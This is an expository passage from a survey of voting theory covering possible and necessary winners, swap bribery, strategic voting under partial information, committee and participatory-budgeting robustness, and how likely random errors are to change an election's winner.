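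If we knew nothing about the fourth voter's ranking, b would not be safe under Borda either, because the ballot a, b, c would elect a by 6 points to 5. A blank ballot could hold any ranking, so missing voters have the same options as manipulators. Lang explains in *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* that a candidate is a possible winner exactly when the missing voters could elect them as a coalition, and a necessary winner exactly when the missing voters could not stop them. Under plurality, this is easy to check during a count. If 80 of 100 ballots are in and a leads b by 45 to 24, with everyone else further behind, b can reach at most 44, so a is a necessary winner.

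Incomplete ballots also cover candidates who join late, which neither distance does. In an example of Lang's, 12 voters use plurality, and a has 5 first places, b has 4 and c has 3. Then a new candidate y joins, and the voters' rankings of y are unknown. If two of a's supporters put y first, b wins with 4 votes to 3 each for a and c, so a is not a necessary winner. But c is not even a possible winner, because at least three of a's supporters and two of b's would have to move to y before c led them both, and y would then have 5 votes to c's 3.

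Lang describes a robust winner as similar to a necessary winner, but for a kind of uncertainty that incomplete ballots generally can't express. With three candidates, a single incomplete ballot can sometimes express it. The completions in the table, for example, are exactly the rankings within one swap of b, c, a. With four candidates, the rankings within one swap of a, b, c, d agree only that a is above c and d, and that b is above d. Any incomplete ballot that allows all of these rankings therefore also allows b, a, d, c, which is two swaps away. In addition, a limit of δ swaps applies to all ballots together, whereas the gaps in each incomplete ballot can be filled independently of the others.

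### Which rules make the winner easy to confirm

In *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, Xia and Conitzer (2014) worked out how hard both problems are when there can be any number of candidates. In the table, "easy" means in P, and "hard" means NP-complete for possible winners and coNP-complete for necessary winners. A tie for first place does not count as a win.

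| Rule | Is c a possible winner? | Is c a necessary winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | easy | easy |
| Borda, k-approval with fixed k ≥ 2 | hard | easy |
| Maximin, Bucklin | hard | easy |
| Plurality with runoff | hard | easy |
| Copeland, ranked pairs, cup, STV | hard | hard |

For plurality with runoff, both entries switch if a tie counts as winning. According to *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023), finding possible winners is NP-complete for every "pure" scoring rule except plurality and veto. The pure rules include all the usual scoring rules. Under Borda and k-approval, the problem stays hard even if each ballot leaves at most four pairs of candidates unordered. If the number of candidates is fixed and all votes count equally, both problems are easy for any rule whose winner is easy to compute.

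The algorithm for necessary winners under a scoring rule looks for a completion in which some rival w has at least as many points as c. It takes each rival in turn, and makes w's points minus c's as large as possible on each ballot separately:

1. If the ballot does not place c above w, put w as high and c as low as the known comparisons allow. Both are possible at once.
2. If the ballot does place c above w, keep only those candidates between them who have to be there. These candidates, together with c and w, form a block. Try the block at every height the known comparisons allow, and choose the height that favours w most.

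c is a necessary winner exactly when no rival w can reach c's total in this way. Each ballot can be completed separately because the gap between two candidates is a sum over ballots, and completing one ballot doesn't restrict how another can be completed.

In the four-voter example, a and b each have 4 Borda points from the three complete ballots. The fourth ballot ranks b above a, possibly with nobody between them, so b gains at least 1 point on a. Against c, b starts 3 points ahead and loses at most 1 of them, when c is first and b second, so b always wins. The block's position on the ballot doesn't matter under Borda, but it does under 2-approval, where c gains a point on w only if the block straddles the second and third places.

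Konczak and Lang had proposed a simpler test, which compares c's worst possible total with w's best possible total. Xia and Conitzer found the mistake in it. Suppose there are two voters under Borda. One ranks w first, c second and d third, and the other says only that c is above w. On the second ballot, c's worst place and w's best place are both second, so the test gives c a worst total of 2 and w a best total of 3. But c and w cannot both be second. Across the three ways to complete the second ballot, c's totals are 3, 3 and 2 and w's are 3, 2 and 2, so w never overtakes c.

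This ballot-by-ballot method fails for Copeland. Suppose a ballot places c above w and leaves d's position open. Putting d above c helps d beat c, and putting d below w helps w beat d, but d can't go in both places. A majority decides each head-to-head contest, so the better choice on one ballot depends on all the others.

Finding possible winners is harder because c has to stay ahead of every other candidate. The proof for Borda again uses the triples problem, with 3t objects and t triples to choose. Here c can win only if a candidate w falls a total of 4t places across the ballots. Each incomplete ballot has w directly above the three objects of one triple, followed by a weak candidate d, and only w's position relative to these four is undecided. Each object that w drops below gains a point, and an object that gains two points catches c. So w can fall far enough only by dropping all four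 places on t ballots whose triples don't overlap.

### From incomplete ballots to priced swaps

Shiryaev and colleagues turned the necessary winner problem into destructive swap bribery, with a construction that Elkind and colleagues had devised for possible winners. To test whether c is a necessary winner:

1. Complete every ballot in any way that fits the known comparisons. If c is not the sole winner, c is not a necessary winner and the test is over.
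2. On each ballot, set the price of swapping two candidates at 0 if the incomplete ballot left their order open, and at 1 otherwise.
3. Give the briber a budget of 0, and check whether the briber can stop c from being the sole winner.

With a budget of zero, the briber can reach exactly the completions of the partial votes. The cheapest way to turn one ballot into another is to swap only the pairs they order differently. If the new ballot fits the known comparisons, all these pairs were open, so the change is free. If it contradicts a known comparison, at least one swap costs 1. So c is a necessary winner exactly when a briber with no money cannot stop c from winning.

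In the four-voter example, we can complete the fourth ballot as b, c, a. The briber can then swap c and a for free to get b, a, c, or swap b and c for free to get c, b, a. Reaching any other ballot requires swapping a and b, which the briber can't afford.

Destructive swap bribery with arbitrary prices is therefore at least as hard as confirming a necessary winner, which gives the hardness results for Copeland, STV and ranked pairs. Confirming a necessary winner is easy under Borda, k-approval, maximin and Bucklin, so the construction doesn't show whether bribery is hard under those rules. The hardness of priced swaps under Borda needed a separate proof, because the construction gives the briber a budget of 0, and the difficulty under Borda lies in choosing which swaps to pay for.

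The construction also does not carry over to the robustness radius, where every swap costs one unit, because it needs swaps of open pairs to be cheaper than swaps of known ones. If all swaps cost the same, a briber with a budget of 0 cannot change anything, and a briber with a larger budget can spend it on known pairs as easily as on open ones. So the radius under Copeland can still be an open problem even though confirming a necessary winner is known to be hard.

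### Manipulators who don't know the other ballots

In the classical theory, a manipulator knows every other ballot. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, replaced this complete knowledge with an information set, which contains every profile of the other voters' ballots that the manipulator considers possible. A dominating manipulation is a dishonest ballot that never gives the manipulator a worse winner than the honest ballot would, and gives a better winner for at least one profile in the set. A voter who refuses to risk a worse winner would lie only if such a ballot exists.

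How often one exists depends on what the voter knows:

- With full information, the set contains a single profile. This is ordinary manipulation, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.
- With no information, no dominating manipulation exists under Borda or under any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. The same holds for every scoring rule if there are at least 6(m−2) other voters, which is 48 with ten candidates.
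- A voter who knows only the current winner still has no reason to lie under plurality. One who knows the scores may have a reason, if their favourite is too far behind to win.
- If the voter knows incomplete ballots, finding a dominating manipulation is NP-hard for Borda, Copeland, maximin and cup, even when each ballot leaves only a few pairs open. It is easy for plurality and veto.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that limiting what voters know is a promising way to prevent strategic voting. The evidence is stronger for withholding everything than for withholding a little. Voters with no information have no risk-free lie to find, while the NP-hardness results for withholding a little concern only the worst case. A voter who accepts a small risk may also lie without a guarantee that it won't backfire.

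A coalition may instead aim to cast ballots that make its favourite a necessary winner, one who wins whatever the unknown votes turn out to be. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) calls this strong manipulation.

Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, measure how much a cautious manipulator has to know. Their RAT-degree (from "risk-avoiding truthfulness") is the smallest k for which knowing k other voters' ballots can reveal a lie that cannot hurt the manipulator and might help. If no such lie ever exists, as under a strategy-proof rule, the RAT-degree is n, the number of voters.

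*Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) studies rules under which each voter names one candidate. If such a rule treats voters alike, elects any candidate whom everyone names, and keeps a winner in place when another voter switches to them, its degree is at most n/2, rounded up.

A rule can have few manipulable profiles and still have a low degree. Consider the rule that elects a fixed candidate z unless all voters name the same person, who then wins. When there are more voters than candidates, this rule has the fewest manipulable profiles of any rule that treats voters alike and lets every candidate win in some profile. Yet its degree is 1. Suppose your favourite is p, you prefer q to z, and you learn that one other voter is naming q. Then p can no longer win, so naming q can't hurt you and might get q elected.

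### Voters who trust a poll only roughly

Voters seldom know other people's ballots, but they often see a poll. In *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014) assume that each voter considers every result within some distance r of the poll possible, without judging how likely each one is. Under plurality, voters switch candidates only if the switch gives them a better winner in at least one of these results and a worse winner in none. Such a switch is a dominating manipulation whose information set is the set of results within distance r of the poll.

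There are several ways to measure the distance. The vote distance counts the voters who change their vote, while the main version counts the votes that have to be added to or removed from the candidates' totals. A voter with r = 0 takes the poll as exact, and if r is as large as the electorate, the poll is useless to them.

Take a poll of 100 voters with 45 for a, 40 for b and 15 for c, and let ties go to the earlier letter. The supporters of a and b have no reason to switch at any r, but c's supporters might:

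| r | A voter who ranks c, b, a | A voter who ranks c, a, b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | stays with c | stays with c |
| 5 | switches to b | stays with c |
| 6 to 30 | switches to b | switches to a |
| 31 or more | stays with c | stays with c |

Without the voter's own ballot, a has 45 votes, b has 40 and c has 14. With r = 4, b can rise to 44, and one more vote only produces a tie, which a wins. With r = 5, b can rise to 45, so a voter who prefers b to a may be able to decide the election. Because a wins ties, a voter who prefers a to b has no reason to switch from c to a until r = 6, when b can be one vote ahead. With r = 31, c can tie with a, so switching from c could make the voter's favourite lose.

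Suppose that 11 of c's 15 supporters rank b second and 4 rank a second. If everyone's r is 4 or less, nobody switches and a wins. If everyone's r is 10, all 15 switch, in whatever order they act, and b wins by 51 votes to 49. If everyone's r is 31 or more, nobody switches and a wins again. Tactical voting in this model needs moderate uncertainty, because voters don't switch if they are sure their ballot can't matter or if they think their favourite might still win.

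Meir and colleagues proved that if all voters have the same r, start by voting honestly and switch one at a time, they stop after at most n(m−1) switches. In their simulations, two candidates often ended up with most of the votes, a pattern called Duverger's law. The simulations support the model but don't test it on people, whose values of r may differ and are hard to measure.

With a fixed r, a voter also either takes a result fully into account or ignores it. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) allows several nested neighbourhoods of a poll, with the voter less confident in results further out. The model also covers incomplete ballots. For example, suppose that two of five plurality voters will choose a, one will choose b, the fourth hesitates between b and c, and the fifth might choose anyone. Then a will get 2 or 3 votes, b from 1 to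 3, and c from 0 to 2.

Local dominance combines the two lines of research. As in the theory of manipulation, voters switch only to get a winner they prefer, and as in the study of robustness, they consider all results near a given one, here the poll. The margin of victory limits strategic voting under any resolute rule. Suppose a voter thinks that up to r other ballots may differ from the poll. Whatever this voter does, the final profile differs from the polled one in at most r + 1 ballots. If the margin in the poll is greater than r + 1, the winner is the same in all of these profiles, so the voter has no reason to lie. A small margin does not always give voters a reason to lie. In the earlier 5 to 4 election between two candidates, the margin is 1, but nobody can gain by lying.

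## How robust are elected committees?

Most of the results so far concern elections with a single winner, who either survives a small change in the votes or doesn't. When voters elect several people at once, such as a council or a shortlist, the result can also change in part. One swap might replace the last person elected with the runner-up, or it might replace everyone. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* therefore uses two measures for committees of k members:

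- The robustness level of a voting rule is the largest number of members that a single adjacent swap can replace in any election. If several committees tie, the level compares each of them with the most similar committee that wins after the swap.
- The robustness radius of an election is the smallest number of adjacent swaps that changes the set of winning committees.

The level describes a rule, while the radius describes one election. It can take hundreds of swaps to change a committee elected by a rule with a level of k, and only one swap to change a committee elected by a rule with a level of 1. Like bounded response, the level limits how much a small change in the votes can alter the result, but it counts replaced members instead of places on a ballot.

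### Ranked ballots

The paper's example is an agency that asks experts to rank research proposals and funds k of them. One expert then realises that they put two proposals in the wrong order. If the agency uses k-Borda, which elects the k candidates with the highest Borda scores, correcting the mistake changes at most one funded proposal. The same is true of SNTV, which elects the k candidates with the most first places, and of the versions of k-approval and Copeland that elect the k highest scorers. Under all these rules, a swap raises at most one candidate's score and lowers at most one other's. The other candidates stay in the same order, so at most one committee member is replaced.

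Under other rules, a single swap can replace every committee member. The proof for STV uses two groups of candidates, each large enough to fill the committee. One candidate from each group is at risk of early elimination, and the two are nearly tied. Whichever is eliminated first, its ballots go to the rest of the other group, which then wins every seat. One swap can change which of them is eliminated first, and therefore which group wins.

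| Rule | Level | Computing the radius |
|---|---|---|
| SNTV, k-approval, k-Borda | 1 | easy |
| Copeland | 1 | NP-hard, but fixed-parameter tractable for few candidates |
| NED, which counts the head-to-head votes that members win or tie against non-members | k | NP-hard, but fixed-parameter tractable for few candidates |
| STV, Chamberlin–Courant | k | NP-hard even for one swap, but fixed-parameter tractable for few candidates or few voters |

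The Chamberlin–Courant rule represents each voter by the committee member they rank highest, and elects the committee whose members get the most Borda points in total from the voters they represent. The paper found no established rule with a level strictly between 1 and k, but such rules are easy to construct. For example, a rule that fills half the seats by k-Borda and the rest by Chamberlin–Courant has a level of roughly k/2.

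This gap is closely related to how hard it is to compute the winners. Suppose a rule elects the committee with the highest score, scores are easy to compute, and the level is 1. A computer can start from an election in which every voter ranks the same k candidates on top, so the winning committee is obvious, and turn it into the real election one swap at a time. After each swap, some winning committee differs from the previous one by at most one member, so with 100 candidates and ten seats, the computer has to check only 901 of about 1.7 × 10¹³ committees. The same method works for any fixed level. Such a rule therefore can't have a fixed level if its winners are NP-hard to find, as they are for Chamberlin–Courant, unless P = NP.

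### Computing the radius for ranked ballots

The table's result for STV holds even with one seat. The easy test for a single swap under STV doesn't apply here, because a committee wins if any way of breaking ties elects it, and this makes winners hard to find. Under Chamberlin–Courant, deciding whether one swap changes the result is NP-hard even when one winning committee is already known.

The algorithm for STV with few voters uses the fact that, with n voters, a candidate who isn't among the top n on any ballot can't win a seat unless the committee is unusually large. Moving a member down to place n + 1 on every ballot therefore unseats them, and this takes at most n² swaps. Candidates far down every ballot also can't affect the result, so the number of possible attacks depends only on n. That number is about 10⁶² for five voters, so the algorithm is of purely theoretical interest.

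*Robustness Radius for Chamberlin-Courant on Restricted Domains* (Misra and Sonar, 2019) gives a more practical algorithm for Chamberlin–Courant when there are few seats. For each possible committee, it computes how many swaps that committee needs to catch up with the winning one. As in the shortcut for a single Borda winner, it starts with the ballots on which the two committees' representatives are closest. With 20 candidates, there are 1,140 possible committees of three to check, but 184,756 of ten.

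Misra and Sonar also examined whether structured preferences make it easier to decide if one swap can change the result. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can stand in a line so that, for any two candidates, everyone who prefers the first is on one side and everyone who prefers the second is on the other. Finding a winning Chamberlin–Courant committee is then easy. But if the preference between two candidates may switch up to six times along the line, deciding whether one swap changes the result is NP-hard. Misra and Sonar left the single-crossing and single-peaked cases open. One complication is that a swap can destroy the structure that makes winners easy to find.

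### How many random swaps it takes

*Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* also reports an experiment. In each run, a computer drew 50 rankings of ten candidates, elected three of the candidates, and then swapped randomly chosen neighbours in the rankings until the result changed or it had made 1,000 swaps. The experiment tested each rule 200 times on each of four sources of rankings: impartial culture, two models in which rankings cluster around one or two central ones, and real rankings of sushi.

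On average, k-Borda needed the most swaps and k-Copeland the second most. Chamberlin–Courant, STV and SNTV were more fragile. Tests with five seats gave similar results. Runs that reached the limit counted as 1,000 swaps, so the averages understate how robust the safest committees were.

SNTV's poor result shows that committees can be easy to change even under a rule with a robustness level of 1. One swap can replace only one member, but when 50 first places are shared among ten candidates, the last person elected and the runner-up are often nearly tied.

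### Approval ballots

When voters approve candidates instead of ranking them, a small change can add an approval, remove one, or move one from one candidate to another on the same ballot. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* examines all three changes under seven rules:

- Approval voting elects the k candidates with the most approvals.
- Satisfaction approval voting gives each voter one point, which they divide equally among the candidates they approve.
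- The approval version of Chamberlin–Courant elects the committee that gives the most voters at least one member they approve.
- Proportional approval voting gives a committee 1 point for the first member a voter approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on.
- GreedyCC and GreedyPAV approximate the previous two rules by filling one seat at a time with whoever adds the most points.
- Phragmén's rule gives all voters imaginary money at the same steady rate. As soon as a candidate's supporters have one unit between them, they spend all their money and the candidate gets a seat.

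| Rule | Level when adding or removing an approval | Level when moving an approval | Computing the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 1 | 1 | easy |
| Satisfaction approval voting | k | 1 | easy |
| Chamberlin–Courant, proportional approval voting | k | k | NP-hard |
| GreedyCC, GreedyPAV, Phragmén | k | k | NP-complete |

In this example, moving one approval replaces the whole committee. Five voters elect two of the candidates a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂. Four of them each approve a different pair of one a and one b. The fifth approves only b₁, then switches to approving only a₁. The table shows how many voters approve at least one member of each committee.

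| Committee | Fifth voter approves b₁ | Fifth voter approves a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| b₁, b₂ | 5 | 4 |
| a₁, a₂ | 4 | 5 |
| a₁, b₁ | 4 | 4 |
| a₁, b₂ | 3 | 4 |
| a₂, b₁ | 4 | 3 |
| a₂, b₂ | 3 | 3 |

Under Chamberlin–Courant, moving this approval replaces both members, and there is no tie before or after. Both change because a voter gains nothing from a second approved member. The two a's have no supporters in common, and neither do the two b's, so each pair represents all of the first four voters. A committee with one a and one b represents one of these voters twice and leaves another unrepresented, so replacing only one member would produce a worse committee than replacing both.

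Proportional approval voting gives the same two results, because a second approved member counts for only half a point. The greedy rules and Phragmén's rule do too, because electing a₁ removes or weakens the support of both b's and leaves a₂ as the strongest remaining candidate. Under approval voting, however, the fifth voter's change only moves one vote from b₁ to a₁. The construction works for any k, using k² + 1 voters, so one voter out of 101 can replace ten members.

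Such examples arise only when two very different committees are almost equally good, and the level doesn't measure how often that happens. Experiments in *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change* (2024) on 100 elections from each of two models suggest that GreedyCC and GreedyPAV committees are fragile in general.

Satisfaction approval voting is fragile for a different reason, which is that it splits each voter's single point equally among the candidates they approve, so adding an approval lowers the score of every other candidate on the ballot. Suppose there are two seats and three voters. The first voter approves a₁ and a₂, the second approves b₁ and b₂, and the third approves b₁, b₂ and eight others. Then b₁ and b₂ win with 0.6 points each, ahead of a₁ and a₂ with 0.5. If the second voter also approves one of the eight others, b₁ and b₂ fall to 0.43, and a₁ and a₂ take both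 seats although their own approvals haven't changed. Moving an approval from one candidate to another keeps the ballot the same size, so only those two scores change and at most one member loses their seat.

The radius is easy to compute under approval voting. If the last member elected leads the runner-up by g approvals, giving the runner-up g more approvals creates a tie. Under satisfaction approval voting, an algorithm can check each pair of member and non-member separately.

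### Keeping particular candidates out

The radius counts any change to the committee, but an attacker may want to exclude particular people. Yang (2020), in *On the Complexity of Destructive Bribery in Approval-Based Multi-winner Voting*, studied an attacker who wants to keep all listed candidates off every winning committee. If the attacker adds or removes individual approvals, the problem is easy for approval voting but NP-hard for satisfaction approval voting, even with one seat.

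The radius, by contrast, is easy to compute under both rules. The difference arises because Yang's problem can require the attacker to elect a particular candidate rather than just stop one. If there is one seat and the list contains everyone except p, the attacker has to make p the only winner. Yang's problem is hard even for approval voting if the attacker pays per ballot and may change several approvals on each.

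### Rules that use chance

Any rule that chooses a committee without randomness must sometimes change it abruptly when one voter changes their ballot. Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat (2025), in *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation*, instead choose the committee by lottery and require the lottery's probabilities to shift only a little when a single ballot changes. Every committee the lottery can pick must still represent voters proportionally.

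Their main rule can be computed in polynomial time. With n voters and k seats, one ballot can change the probability of any outcome by at most about k³/n, ignoring a constant and logarithmic factors. They also proved that under any rule that guarantees even a weak form of proportional representation, a single voter can change some candidate's chances by about k/n. With five seats and 10,000 voters, k³/n is about 1%, but with 50 candidates the logarithmic factors multiply this by about 20, so the guarantee is useful only for large electorates.

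### Participatory budgeting

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects their city should fund. The funded projects are like a committee whose members have different prices and must fit within a budget. *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) studies how easily the results change when voters' approvals change.

The simplest rule, GreedyAV, goes through the projects from most to fewest approvals and funds each one that still fits the budget. Even with a single voter, it is NP-complete to decide whether a given number of changed approvals can get a project p funded. This is hard because an approval for another project may help p more than an approval for p itself. Suppose the budget is 100, and the projects x, y and p, in order of approvals, cost 60, 45 and 50. Only x gets funded. If y overtakes x, then y gets funded, x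 no longer fits, and p does.

Boehmer and colleagues therefore ran simulations on 460 real elections from Pabulib, a public library of participatory budgeting data. They redrew each approval or non-approval with a probability called the noise level, using a method meant to keep the expected number of approvals per voter the same. For each election, they looked for the lowest noise level, up to 25%, at which the set of funded projects changed in most of 100 trials. Besides GreedyAV, they tested GreedyCost, which ranks projects by approvals per unit of cost, Phragmén's rule, and the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they approve. The table shows how many of the 460 results changed at or below each noise level.

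| Rule | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyAV | 17 | 34 | 77 |
| GreedyCost | 41 | 67 | 128 |
| Phragmén | 47 | 86 | 151 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 75 | 121 | 187 |

Most results were stable under every rule, but the two proportional rules were more fragile. Under these rules, an extra approval also changes how supporters share the cost of a project, which affects what they can afford later. The changes were usually small, and on average more than 95% of funded projects kept their funding at every noise level under every rule.

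A few real votes were extremely close. In the 2019 vote in Wrzeciono Młociny, in Warsaw, a project costing 185,472 złoty had 268 approvals, one fewer than a project costing 30,000 złoty. When GreedyAV reached the expensive project, there wasn't enough money left for it, so three cheaper but less popular projects were funded instead. Two more approvals would have put the expensive project ahead of the 30,000 złoty one and got it funded. One of the three cheaper projects, with 209 approvals, would then have lost its funding without losing any supporters. Changing about 102 random approvals, or 0.24% of the total, changed the result in most trials.

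Boehmer and colleagues recommend a robustness analysis after every participatory budgeting vote, so that cities can treat nearly tied projects as tied and perhaps fund them all. Proposers of a losing project may also want to know how close it came to winning. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes a project with 496 votes that would have won if some of its supporters (fewer than 10%) had not also approved rival projects.

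*Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control* (2026) instead measures the smallest number of rival projects that would have to drop out for a losing project to be funded, which corresponds to control of candidates. This number can mislead, because a project that wins when certain rivals drop out may still lose when others that cost twice as much drop out. The paper also estimates each losing project's chance of being funded after one, two or three other projects drop out.

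## How likely is a random error to change the winner?

The robustness radius and the margin of victory measure the fewest changes that could make a winner lose. Accidental errors rarely fall where they do the most damage. Some help the winner, others cancel out and many have no effect, so a winner who would lose after two well-placed swaps may still win after hundreds of random ones. The probability that errors change the winner is therefore a more useful measure when the errors are accidental.

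### Two candidates

Suppose that very many voters choose between two candidates, each as if by tossing a fair coin, and that a machine misreads each vote independently with probability ε. The probability that the misread votes produce a different winner is about

arccos(1 − 2ε)/π,

which is 6.4% if ε is 1%. Peres, in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, calls this result classical, credits it to work by Sheppard in 1899 and Guilbaud in 1966, and gives a short proof:

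1. Count each vote as +1 for one candidate or −1 for the other, so that the sign of the total decides the winner. With many voters, the true total and the recorded total both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 1 − 2ε.
2. Two such totals behave like the horizontal position of a random point before and after a rotation by the angle α whose cosine is 1 − 2ε. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre.
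3. The winner changes if the rotation carries the point across the vertical axis, which happens with probability α/π.

When the error rate ε is small, the probability that the winner changes is about (2/π)√ε, so four times as many errors only double the risk. The number of voters doesn't matter as long as it is large. If a million voters choose by coin toss, the lead is typically around 1,000 votes, and 10,000 misread votes, most of which cancel out, shift it by around 200. With four million voters and the same error rate, both the lead and the shift double.

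Most real electorates are less evenly split. If 51% of a million voters choose the same candidate, the lead is 20,000 votes, and misreading 1% of the votes at random has practically no chance of reversing it. The 6.4% is an average over many elections with almost no risk and a few that are very close. At this size and error rate, the risk is about 16% for a lead of 200 votes, 2.4% for 400, and less than one in a million for 1,000.

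The errors cancel out only if the machine misreads both candidates' votes at the same rate. If it misread 1% of the votes for one candidate and none for the other, the lead would shift by about 10,000 votes instead of 200.

In large two-candidate elections, majority voting withstands random errors better than other rules that give both candidates an equal chance and no voter much influence. *Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2020) surveys this theorem, which is due to Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz. A dictatorship has a lower risk, equal to ε, but only because an error must fall on the dictator's ballot to change the winner.

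Random errors are more likely to change the winner under an electoral college than under a single majority vote. Suppose that 51 states of equal size each hold a majority vote, and whoever wins more states wins the election. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) analyzes such systems by applying the formula twice. If 1% of votes are misread, each state's winner changes with probability 6.4%, and using 6.4% as the new error rate gives a probability of about 16% that the election's winner changes. Heilman puts this risk at 5.7 times that of a single majority vote, but the ratio holds only when errors are so rare that two states seldom change winners together. At an error rate of 1%, about three states change winners on average, and the ratio is about 2.5.

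### Single swaps in the worst profile

With more than two candidates, an error can be a swap of two adjacent candidates in one voter's ranking. *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments* (Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka, 2007) measures a voting rule's robustness by the probability that one such swap, chosen uniformly at random, leaves the winner unchanged in the profile where that probability is lowest.

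| Rule | Share of swaps that leave the winner in place, in the worst profile | With ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | (m−2)/(m−1) to (m−1)/m | 89% to 90% |
| Bucklin | at least (m−2)/(m−1) | at least 89% |
| Plurality with runoff | at least (m−5/2)/(m−1) | 83% to 86% |
| Copeland, maximin | at most 1/(m−1) | at most 11% |
| Borda | at most 1/m | at most 10% |

The upper bounds come from examples with suitable numbers of voters. Under plurality, a swap can change the winner only if it changes the top of a ballot, and with ten candidates only one swap in nine does. Under Borda, every swap moves a point from one candidate to another. The worst profile for Borda has m equally large groups of voters. Each group ranks the candidates in the same circular order but starts with a different one, so all candidates tie and one of them, c, wins on a tie-break. Any swap that moves another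 candidate up unseats c, so only one swap in m leaves c the winner.

Procaccia and colleagues also show that if at least a share s of single swaps leaves the winner unchanged in every profile, then k random swaps leave the winner unchanged with probability at least sᵏ. Under plurality with ten candidates, this guarantees a probability of at least 55% after five swaps but only about 9% after 20, so the bound is useful only when there are few errors.

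They conclude that plurality is robust and Borda fragile, but the greatest possible radius is much larger under Borda than under plurality. Both results are correct because they describe opposite extremes. Plurality does well in a tie, where every point matters, because it ignores most swaps. The greatest radius comes from the profile in which the winner is furthest ahead, and Borda lets a winner build a very large lead.

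The two extremes don't show which rule is safer in an ordinary election. In the three-voter example with six candidates, w wins under both rules. It remains the sole winner after all 15 possible swaps under Borda, but after only 13 under plurality.

### Counting the profiles that elect a candidate

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2021), in *Winner Robustness via Swap- and Shift-Bribery*, ask how likely candidate c is to win if all profiles at swap distance exactly r from a given profile are equally likely. This probability is the fraction of those profiles in which c wins.

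In an earlier example, two voters rank y, x, z and x, y, z, and x wins under Borda on a tie-break. We saw there that x wins in two of the four profiles at distance 1, and it wins in six of the eight at distance 2. The probability that x wins therefore falls from 100% to 50% and then rises to 75%, so more errors do not always make a change of winner more likely.

Counting all the profiles at a given distance r is easy. Counting those that elect c is called counting swap bribery, because it amounts to counting the ways a briber could make c win with exactly r swaps. The class #P contains the counting versions of problems in NP, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. A counting problem can be #P-hard even if it is easy to decide whether a solution exists.

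Under plurality, for example, finding the fewest swaps that elect a candidate is easy, but Boehmer and colleagues proved that counting the ways to elect a candidate by swaps is #P-hard. Their proof starts from a problem about two groups of people and a list of acceptable pairs, each with one person from each group. Deciding whether one can choose k pairs from the list so that no person is in two of them is easy, but counting the ways to do so is #P-hard.

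Their election has one candidate for each person, plus candidates a, b and p. Since p has n points and can't gain any, p is among the winners only if nobody has more than n. At the start, b has n + k points and a has n − k. Three swaps, each on a separate ballot, can move a surplus point from b to someone in one group, then to an acceptable partner in the other group, and finally to a. For p to win with 3k swaps, k points must move this way, each through a different pair, so the number of profiles that elect p equals the number of ways to form k pairs.

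The table compares the decision and counting problems when every swap has weight one. "Few swaps" and "few voters" mean that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of swaps or voters, respectively.

| Task | Plurality: is it possible? | Plurality: in how many ways? | Borda: is it possible? | Borda: in how many ways? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elect c by any swaps | easy | hard, but tractable for few voters | hard, but tractable for few swaps | hard; few swaps is open |
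| Elect c by moving only c up | easy | easy | hard, but tractable for few swaps | hard, but tractable for few swaps |
| Stop c by moving only c down | easy | easy | easy | hard |

For plurality with any swaps, there is strong evidence that counting remains intractable even when the number of swaps is small. The same is true of all three Borda counting problems when the number of voters is small.

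The last two rows reverse the usual pattern, in which stopping a candidate is no harder than electing one. Under Borda, moving c up r places gives c exactly r more points. Any rival who would still be ahead has to lose at least one point, and each place c moves up takes a point from only one rival. An algorithm therefore has to keep track of at most r rivals. When c moves down, any number of rivals may be close enough to catch up, so there is no such limit. Boehmer and colleagues say this is the first election problem they know of in which the destructive version is harder.

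Several earlier papers had studied a candidate's probability of winning. Bachrach, Betzler and Faliszewski (2010) treated all completions of incomplete ballots as equally likely and asked how likely a candidate is to win, rather than just whether they could win. In *On the evaluation of election outcomes under uncertainty*, Hazon, Aumann, Kraus and Wooldridge gave each voter a list of possible rankings with a probability for each, and found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a candidate's chance of winning when the number of candidates is fixed. Baumeister and Hogrebe, in *Complexity of Election Evaluation and Probabilistic Robustness*, studied both models and a third in which ballots change by random swaps. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* has since extended the counting problem to committees, with random changes to approvals instead of swaps.

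Computational hardness matters less here than for the radius, because a computer can estimate a probability by sampling. It draws random profiles at the chosen distance, finds the winner of each and records how often c wins. With 500 samples, the chance that the estimate is off by more than ten percentage points is below 0.1%. Sampling can't replace computing the radius, because 500 samples will probably miss an outcome that occurs once in a million profiles.

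### Experiments on synthetic elections

Boehmer and colleagues applied this method to 800 synthetic elections, each with ten candidates and 100 voters. The elections came from several models, in which voters ranked candidates at random, ranked them by distance in an imaginary space, or tended to copy one another. After excluding elections with tied winners, the researchers drew 500 profiles at each of 20 distances from each remaining election. These distances ranged from 5% to 100% of the maximum of 4,500 swaps.

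They measure robustness with the 50%-winner threshold, the smallest tested distance at which the original winner wins less than half of the sampled profiles. Thresholds near 0.5 are about the highest one can expect, because reversing half of all pairs makes a ballot essentially random.

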